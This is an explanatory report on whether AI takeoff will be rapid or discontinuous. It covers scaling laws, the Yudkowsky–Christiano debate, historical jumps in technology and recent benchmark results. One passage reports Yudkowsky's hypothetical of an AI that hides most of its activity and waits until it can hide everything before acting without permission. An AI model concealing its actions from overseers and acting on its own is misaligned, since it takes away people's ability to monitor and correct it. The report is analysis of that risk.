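# The case for rapid, discontinuous AI takeoff, and the use of scaling laws to argue against a plateau

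## What takeoff, discontinuity and plateau mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the transition from systems at about human level in most cognitive work to systems far above it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that outdid every person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits Good with introducing the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the result. Researchers disagree about how long the transition would take and whether it would be smooth or happen in a jump, and some doubt that it will happen at all. The dispute has become more practical since AI companies began to hand research to their own systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026),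 a paper by more than twenty academics, company researchers and policy specialists, reports that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it.

### How a language model learns and runs

The AI systems this report discusses are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training is the search for good parameter values, and it has two main stages.

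In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. At each position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry to the extent that they help it predict text, without anyone entering them directly.

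The score for this is the loss. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, reverse the sign, and average over a large body of text:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct token)

where N is the number of tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 in 8 every time has a loss of 3 bits per token. If it improves to 1 in 4, the loss drops to 2. Lower is better, but zero is out of reach, since nobody can predict with certainty how a stranger will finish a sentence.

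After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is poor at carrying out tasks. In reinforcement learning, developers give it tasks, often ones whose results a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing software that has to pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make whatever led to success more likely. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains, so a chart of loss can miss much of the improvement.

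The finished model runs by producing one token, adding it to the text, and repeating. Software can also carry out computer commands that the model writes and return the results to it, so the model can work on a task for hours.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to develop and run AI, counted in arithmetic operations. A company has to split its compute between training new models, running existing ones and testing research ideas. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles its chips and finds a training method that gets the same result with a third of the calculation, its effective compute grows sixfold.

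### How long a takeoff lasts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, timed takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries; the research group AI Impacts repeats these durations in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives the equation that goes with them:

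rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Optimization power grows slowly while people supply the effort. Once the system itself supplies it, each gain in intelligence adds to optimization power, and the speed of the takeoff depends on whether recalcitrance rises as fast.

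Others have used the same adjectives for different durations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, say that a fast takeoff can last months and a slow one can last only years. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms but fast in theirs. The term *rapid takeoff* avoids this conflict because it covers any takeoff that lasts months or a few years at most, whether smooth or sudden.

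Takeoff is hard to measure because neither its start, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI across the board), nor its end, "superintelligence", is sharply defined. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls both terms slippery. She adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version of it, which makes the takeoff they have to forecast longer. Her own measure is progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view she describes, AI improves itself beyond comprehension within months, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated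 factories and chip plants, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about AI risk expect no takeoff, with research speeding up only somewhat or keeping its old pace.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a continuous acceleration, defines a slow takeoff by the growth of world output. Output must double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to what the world is used to, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would therefore bring the fastest growth on record.

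AI Impacts searched estimates of past output for growth that met the same standard, a doubling in some number of years with no earlier doubling within four times that number. It found two cases, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for that period are sparse.

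A small model shows how abrupt a "slow" takeoff could feel. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and lets AI output triple every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then starts when AI output equals human output, and the total goes from two to four times human output. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total had roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary human growth makes up the small shortfall. Christiano's test therefore classes this takeoff as slow, although AI output has gone from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output instead quadruples each year, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is half of human output. Total output has then grown by only about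 half in the previous four years, ordinary human growth is too small to make up the difference, and the test classes the takeoff as fast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, objected that the test works only if growth figures have time to react. He mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so no one would ever record a year of 3,000% growth. One can reject that scenario and still accept the narrower point that output measures AI's effect on the economy, which may lag well behind its capabilities.

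Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They measure the acceleration against the field's recent pace, not against the economy. If progress ran ten times as fast as today, a year's worth would take about five weeks. The definition has no fixed starting or finishing level, and Chan and colleagues concede that it still needs to be turned into a precise criterion. The same event can meet one of the three definitions and not another. If one company's systems made five years of progress in six months without being released, Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom would call it at least a moderate takeoff if it went from human level to superintelligence. Christiano's test would not yet show any change.

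### Speed and continuity

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from whether it contains a jump. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes all four combinations. AI could improve slowly and steadily, or slowly with occasional jumps. It could also improve very fast without a jump, if the time it takes to double in ability shrank from a year to a month to a week, or it could jump on top of such an acceleration. The chapter treats continuity as a measure of surprise, so a path is continuous, however steep, if people could have forecast it from earlier data.

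Much of the older literature did not distinguish speed from discontinuity, using "fast" to mean sudden and "slow" to mean smooth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, another LessWrong essay, separates them by looking at what happens before AI reaches human level. In Bostrom's picture, research speeds up abruptly when AI reaches human level, because only then can AI improve itself. In Christiano's picture, weaker AI has already been speeding up research somewhat, so progress accelerates gradually. Both pictures end with about the same rate of progress. If the underlying problems are equally hard in both, the gradual path reaches human level sooner, because AI has been helping with research for longer.

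Some people dislike the name "slow takeoff" because a continuous takeoff can still be rapid. The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, weakly expects a smooth takeoff to need less calendar time than a sharp one, since AI would contribute to AI research throughout. He fears that policymakers who hear "slow" will conclude that they have many years, and he would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a continuous takeoff to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only a little higher than the one next to it. The post reviews a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. In older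 writing, this would count as a "slow" takeoff because it is continuous.

### What counts as a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a single step far above the past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a test score has risen by 2 points a year for a long time and a new system gains 20 points, that system has jumped ten years. On a trend of 10 points a year, the same gain would be a jump of two years, which few people would find remarkable. For a quantity that grows by doubling, we count doublings instead of points. If chips have doubled in speed every two years and a new one is eight times as fast as the last, it has made three doublings at once, a jump of six years.

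AI Impacts gives a real example from computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. The method leaves some room for judgment, because someone has to decide how to extend the old trend, and a system can jump on one measure while staying on trend on another. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters made by a new brand, because the first scooter would count as an infinite but uninteresting jump.

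An intelligence explosion need not be a discontinuity. AI Impacts points out that each step in a feedback loop comes only a little faster than the one before, although the steps together may look like a jump to anyone outside. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuity" more broadly, to include a sudden change in the rate of progress. Such a change creates a kink in the curve, not a gap, and years of past progress are a poor unit for measuring it.

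### Four things that people call a plateau

Commentators who say AI has "hit a wall" may mean any of four events, only one of which is a lasting halt in the improvement of AI capabilities.

The loss may stop falling. Text is never fully predictable, so every loss curve has a floor, and once the loss is close to that floor, further training lowers it very little.

A plateau in the strict sense means that AI abilities stop growing. The loss can keep falling during a plateau, since a model could get better at predicting the spelling of rare surnames without gaining any useful skill. Reinforcement learning can also add skills while the pretraining loss stays flat.

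Scores on a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, may plateau because they are near the maximum, even if models are still improving. Once the best models answer 98 of 100 questions correctly, a much more capable model can gain at most two points, and none if the answer key is wrong on those two.

Finally, each gain may require more resources than the last, which economists call diminishing returns. If, for illustration, every equal improvement takes ten times as much compute as the one before, a graph of progress against spending seems to level off. But if companies multiply their compute by ten every two years, they still get one such improvement every two years, for as long as they can pay. Diminishing returns are common in research. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required more and more research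 labour.

A halt will come at some point. Ord makes the point with the logistic equation, in which A is the ability of an AI system, k its initial growth rate and K a ceiling:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The growth rate, as a share of A, is k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of the ceiling, this rate is 99% of its initial value, and the curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. At half the ceiling, the rate has halved, and after that the curve flattens. Early data are therefore of very little use for estimating where the ceiling is. Ord adds that the ceiling may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point, in which case a great deal can happen before growth levels off. The dispute over a plateau is thus about how high it is, and whether abilities level off before AI can do AI research or long after.

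### Two routes to rapid takeoff

The breakthrough route depends on one missing idea. AI Impacts calls the argument "one algorithm". If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might discover it in very few steps, perhaps only one, and because the discovery is so valuable, that step would bring an enormous gain. On this view, present systems lack the idea, and whoever finds it will have a system far more capable than any that existed a week earlier. Christiano is among those who reject this view. AI Impacts also notes that researchers may have already found the algorithm in deep learning, the technique behind language models. In that case, they mostly need to supply it with enough hardware, and one would ordinarily expect progress to be continuous.

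That second branch is close to the scaling route, which asks for no new idea of comparable size. It has five premises.

1. *More input keeps lowering loss.* Larger models, with more text and more compute, go on predicting text better, along a curve that researchers have fitted to the models trained so far (a scaling law).
2. *Lower loss brings new abilities.* Better prediction of text carries over into work that people care about, including work that earlier models could not do.
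3. *The inputs can keep growing.* Companies can find the data, chips, electric power and money for long enough.
4. *The abilities come to include AI research.* Models learn to do the whole job, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting them as well as writing the code.
5. *Automated research speeds itself up enough to outrun diminishing returns.* Better AI makes for more and better automated researchers, who produce better AI still, and the gain from each round exceeds the growing difficulty of the next.

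If the first four premises are true, AI will get past any plateau and become able to do AI research, but progress could still continue at roughly today's pace. The case for acceleration depends on the fifth premise, and Chan and colleagues concentrate on the version that involves only software. New software can be used in research almost immediately, whereas building factories for new hardware takes years. A software-driven intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, with chips and human researchers held fixed. Whether it happens depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if r is above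 1, the same time if r is exactly 1, and longer if r is below 1.

The kinds of plateau affect this argument differently. A floor under the loss would contradict the first premise. If abilities stopped improving while the loss kept falling, that would contradict the second. Rising costs would contradict the third premise only if they outgrew the supply of inputs, and the fifth only if they outgrew the returns. A saturated benchmark contradicts none of the five premises, but it can no longer be used to check them.

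## The argument that one breakthrough could cause a jump

I. J. Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but not how quickly, since each generation might still take a decade to design the next. Later writers tried to explain why the process would be fast and why it might start with a jump. Most of their opponents accept that AI will help build better AI but doubt that this will lead to anything sudden.

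### From Good to Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky made his fullest attempt at this argument in a 2013 paper, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, recounts one of the paper's examples, a partly imagined argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to keep its pace even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky supposes minds that run a million times as fast as ours and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether they would still need a year and a half to double the number of transistors.

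If thinking were the only input, the doubling time would shrink to about 47 seconds. Nobody expects that, because chip designers also need factories and experiments, which do not speed up with thought. But the example shows that past growth rates depended on the minds that produced them, so those rates may not hold if the minds change. Yudkowsky expects better thinking to matter more than faster thinking.

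A year later, Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement in intelligence as the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. Suppose optimization power is proportional to the system's own intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Neither case produces a jump, which would require an abrupt change in optimization power or recalcitrance. A breakthrough would be an abrupt fall in recalcitrance. If a problem became a hundred times easier, the same researchers would make as much progress in a year as they would have made in a century at the old rate.

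The relation cannot be used to predict such a fall, because recalcitrance is defined as whatever value makes the relation balance. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and both sides of the debate have looked for it in evolution, the history of technology and AI itself.

### Why a worse version should come first

Yudkowsky's first prominent opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, who debated him on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that once human-like AI existed, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which people invented gears, then steam engines, then railways. Each invention made the next one easier, and industrialization didn't happen at any particular moment. Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded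 human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, so that prediction has held up poorly, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes.

Paul Christiano argues for gradual change without relying on uploads. He reasons that if people can build something hugely valuable now, they could probably have built a somewhat worse version a little earlier, and that version would still be very valuable. Its makers would sell it and attract investment, and competitors would work on improving it. By the time anyone had a system that could otherwise have been decisive, everyone else would be using systems nearly as good, so the new one would give its owner only a modest lead.

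Much planning depends on whether he is right. In Christiano's scenario, people can test slightly weaker systems and governments get some warning, but no single actor controls the outcome. In Yudkowsky's scenario, transformative AI arrives while most people still think it is thirty years away. Whoever has it first controls what happens next, but has to rely on safety methods that nobody has been able to test.

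Yudkowsky accepts that a worse version will come first but denies that it has to matter. An hour before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, their uranium pile was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He asks which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

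He adds that a small difference in ability can sometimes produce a large difference in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Regulation can have a similar effect, since it could keep a competent self-driving car off the roads for years without slowing an AI that acts without permission.

Christiano is less certain of slow takeoff than his role in the debate suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave fast takeoff a probability of about one third. In an online discussion, he put it at around 30%, using his own test based on world output, and gave 10–20% to the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagines.

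When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued directly in 2021, they struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on. Both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to end suddenly with everyone's death. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, though that question had no clear bearing on takeoff.

### The step from apes to humans

Advocates of a jump most often cite the example of evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, it produced animals with slightly better memories or a few more instincts. Then, in about seven million years, one line of apes developed language, mathematics and spacecraft. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase produced a species that could take over the planet. AI systems might likewise grow a hundredfold several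 times with unremarkable results, then become that capable after one more hundredfold increase.

The Astral Codex Ten post compares the timescale of evolution with that of AI. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since the 1950s, the seven million years from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence correspond to about one year. An AI at chimpanzee level could hardly double the world's output, so reaching human level a year later would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The post calls the comparison very forced.

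Christiano concedes that the example is awkward for him. He answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction as chimpanzees, which overlaps only a little with what makes humans powerful. A simple change could therefore greatly improve their ability at technology and science, because evolution had not been selecting for it. The post compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its revenue leaps when it finally hires salespeople, but only because the managers had ignored something obvious for years. AI developers optimize directly for usefulness, so they should find such gains along the way. AI Impacts suggests that human success may also owe more to groups than to individuals, since language let people pass on and accumulate discoveries. In that case, individual intelligence need not have jumped.

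Yudkowsky replies that selection for chipping flint and outwitting other humans produced brains that could also build nuclear power stations without further biological change. Because natural selection adds a few genes at a time, he infers that some fairly small alteration to an ape's brain must open up many fields at once, and that if such a change exists for brains, one may exist for software. He grants that the path will look somewhat different when people deliberately aim for generality.

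I would separate the claim that such a small change exists from the claim that competing companies would miss it until late. Human evolution is decent evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for the second, because evolution, unlike companies, does not deliberately search for improvements.

### A missing insight

A jump of this kind would require a discovery that companies are looking for and have not made. Yudkowsky thinks the important inventions of the past came from new ideas, not from more of the old ones. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima, for example, was not a bigger version of an earlier bomb, and he expects the first transformative AI to be something other than an existing language model with more parameters. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect the idea could be simple. One is that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly. Another is that some people find it conceivable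 that the mental moves needed to play the board game Go are basically all that a large class of intellectual work requires.

AI Impacts finds this argument weak. People have invented many simple things, yet big jumps are rare, so simplicity alone does not make a jump likely. AI Impacts would change its mind if it had both strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

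A related argument is that a new kind of technology can start at a high level on a measure that did not exist before. For example, the width of aeroplanes did not grow gradually from zero, because the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts replies that if a measure matters, people have usually been making progress on some broader version of it by other means. If an AI transformed the economy through a wholly new ability, it would also have to affect an existing measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

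AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, is the best example for Yudkowsky's side. He says it added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano says the jump happened because too few people cared about computer Go to take the intermediate steps that would have made progress smooth. He makes the testable prediction that there will be far fewer such jumps if investors put trillions of dollars into AI.

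### A threshold for self-improvement

Even without a new idea, AI might pass a point at which its improvements to itself begin to sustain one another. Suppose that each improvement leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, a single initial improvement leads in the end to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Nuclear physicists use the same arithmetic for neutrons, and Yudkowsky borrows it: between 0.999 and 1.001 lies the difference between a pile of metal and a bomb.

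Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. A programmer who works faster with a coding assistant is already part of the self-improvement loop. As AI gets better, researchers will need less human labour for each advance, and they will need only a tiny amount for a while before they need none. Yudkowsky objects that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building crude AI in about 10,000 years, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms.

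The formula gives some support to each of them. It has a sharp threshold at k = 1. But when k is 0.9, each advance already produces ten times its direct effect, which anyone measuring research output would notice. Growth is also slow just above the threshold. When k is 1.001, doubling takes about 700 rounds. A round lasts a tiny fraction of a second in a nuclear bomb, but might last weeks in AI research. A jump would need either very short rounds or a sudden rise in k to well above 1, for instance because of a new idea, and then the threshold is no longer a separate argument for a jump.

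*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* doubts that the nuclear analogy fits at all. AI has no obvious counterpart to losing neutrons, so any AI that can reliably improve itself will eventually make progress, and the important question is how long each step takes. The post also argues that an AI could do two thirds of the work of AI research without being able to do all of it, just as interns in many laboratories do most of the work but still need a professor for the hard parts. A more recent essay in the newsletter Interconnects, *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. It notes that coding assistants have already made some hard problems in training larger models approachable. This favours Christiano's view that self-improvement starts gradually, but how fast it proceeds later depends on the returns to research effort.

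### Unused hardware

An overhang is a large existing stock of some resource, usually computer hardware, that a new algorithm can exploit at once. According to AI Impacts, one might arise because searching for a workable design for a general AI probably takes far more computation than training one such system, and training takes far more than running it. Whoever succeeds in the search will therefore have plenty of hardware to run copies. For example, if a company trains a system on 10,000 chips and each copy needs one chip, it can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends.

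AI Impacts objects that all software is like this. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of machines overnight, but the effect is small because those machines already had a player that was nearly as good. Similarly, the 10,000 chips would already have been running the previous model. A large stock of hardware multiplies the new algorithm's advantage over the old one, so if the advantage is small, the result is too. If someone had found software for human-level AI when computers were doing nothing comparable, there would have been a jump, but the software would have caused it, not the stock of hardware.

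The unused hardware that the argument assumes is also hard to explain. If more computation brought outsized gains, researchers would already have been buying it, unless the new algorithm could use hardware in ways the old one could not.

A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a breakthrough could cause a jump by changing how much computation a problem needs. An old method might need far more computation as problems get larger, and a new method might avoid that rapid growth, making tasks that were far out of reach easy on existing machines. Christiano replied that he knew of no such case with a significant economic effect, and that even one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff. The reader could offer only a niche example from unpublished research.

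A hardware overhang makes a jump bigger without making it more likely. The overhang has grown a good deal since 2008 because companies have built vast data centres for language models, which would already be available to run a much better algorithm.

### How often past technologies jumped

Arguing from examples is weak because the other side can always offer another one. The Astral Codex Ten post calls this "reference class tennis". Someone who wants AI to be gradual compares it with the Industrial Revolution, and someone who wants it to be sudden compares it with the atomic bomb. A count of cases is better evidence than a few chosen examples, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, is the most thorough attempt at one.

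The researchers collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, from searches and from public submissions, for which they offered a bounty. They found 38 measures with usable historical data, from about 21 areas of technology. For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, judging by eye, they thought the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

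Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had a large one. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Approximate jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | 400 |
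| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | the same | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy by weight | 7,000 |
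| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The 32% is too high as a base rate because the researchers went looking for jumps, and they describe it as something like an upper bound. In an independent investigation, Nuño Sempere found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about 4 of the 50 (8%) would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard. Both figures cover long stretches of history, so the chance in any given decade is much lower. The AI Impacts trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years.

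*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines ten such events, and many were less impressive than the size of their jumps suggests. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but was a commercial failure. Its jump also shrinks from 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13 if ships are assumed to have been growing along an accelerating curve already. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than roughly 1,400 words. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

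This fits a broader pattern in the data. Measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other measures. Christiano's theory would predict something like this, since people do not put steady effort into a feature that is not the point of the product. Grace leaves open whether effort makes jumps rarer. Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin caused none on any measure of syphilis that the researchers tried, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate one, though the data are poor.

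Other cases support Yudkowsky's argument. Aeroplanes improved gradually in both speed and range, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they reached that range in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone watching the right trends could have predicted the jump, as Grace points out about a similar case with missiles. AI could follow this pattern if, for example, poor reliability held back a system whose other abilities had long been superhuman.

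Nuclear weapons are the closest example in the list to a missing insight. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, a chain reaction needs a critical mass, and the United States spent an enormous sum on the project almost as soon as anyone understood it was possible. But the jump was in energy per unit of weight, and the data do not clearly show that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to make an explosion.

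Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new class of materials and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would more likely be the start of a faster trend than a one-off gain.

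### Jumps in AI's own record

Only two of the 38 trends, computer chess and image recognition, came from AI, and neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. In image recognition, AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom by winning a 2012 contest, was only a few years ahead of its predecessors. But the contest had been running for two years, so there was hardly a trend to compare it with.

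The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, dates from 2017. The GPT series of transformers mostly continued the existing trend, even though the transformer seems like a good candidate for a jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Matthew Barnett, who looked at the GPT models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss (a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8).

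The essayist Gwern thought this missed the point. He argued that such trends are made of a series of S-shaped curves, and continue only if someone finds the next curve in time. He added that people could not tell in advance from the perplexity figures at what score a model would stop being a toy. Christiano responded by offering predictions of gradual change for whatever measure his critics preferred, including jobs, revenue and benchmarks, and was sceptical of anyone who would not name one.

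Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, look more like a change of speed than a jump. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. According to its undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, later that year. At the earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year, a 15-point gain would have taken just under two years, so the new pace puts the field less than a year further ahead of the old trend each year.

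The most dramatic recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, where reported scores went from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. The benchmark consists of small interactive environments whose rules the model has to work out for itself. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and, on 3 September, 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra's score was on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

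This jump is hard to estimate in years of progress because the test did not exist in earlier years. From March to July, scores rose by about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the next 32.5 points would have taken a little over four months, but they took six weeks, so GPT-6 Astra was about three months early. If we instead assume that models had slowly risen to 0.5% over the several years before the test existed, the same scores imply a jump of centuries. AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero for this reason, and ARC-AGI-3 started very close to zero.

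The jump on ARC-AGI-3 does not seem to reflect a jump in general ability. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That rise of about 16 points a year is close to the trend since 2024. The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends heavily on the harness. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure and says it is not claiming that the model is artificial general intelligence.

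Still, the episode is a problem for anyone who took Christiano to mean that heavy investment would make progress smooth on every measure. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in 2026, yet within months AI systems went from almost entirely lacking a skill that people find easy to mostly having it. Christiano could fairly reply that no one had been working on this test before March. An index that averages many skills can stay on trend while individual skills appear suddenly, one after another. Whether AI could jump in the way Yudkowsky fears then depends on whether one of those skills matters far more than the rest.

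### Byrnes's case for a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that such a skill exists and that language models lack it. He means the ability to figure out unfamiliar things for oneself, as people do when they found companies or start new sciences. Humans do all this with essentially one brain design, compact enough for the genome to specify. Byrnes thinks a single learning method, used throughout the cortex, the brain's outer layer, accounts for most of this ability, and that neuroscientists do not yet understand it. Researchers are looking for that method now, and he expects superintelligence to follow very soon after they find it.

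His estimates are extreme, and he offers them as guesses. He thinks superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research once a system of the new kind does anything impressive that language models cannot. He contrasts that with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff through language models. He expects the new approach to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly at once, since a single training run might be enough. He also thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it.

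Byrnes's argument does not rely on AI improving itself, because he expects a system built with the right method to pass the disputed stage before it can do excellent AI research. In Bostrom's terms, he thinks recalcitrance will be low once researchers have that method, whereas people who expect a rapid takeoff from language models think recalcitrance is high and rising but that optimization power will rise faster.

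Byrnes thinks the early stages would attract little notice because a brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Language models are useful early because they start by imitating an enormous amount of human writing. Most of the research on a brain-like system would go into getting it to ordinary competence, and during that time language models would outperform it. After that, he expects it to pass human level with a little more training.

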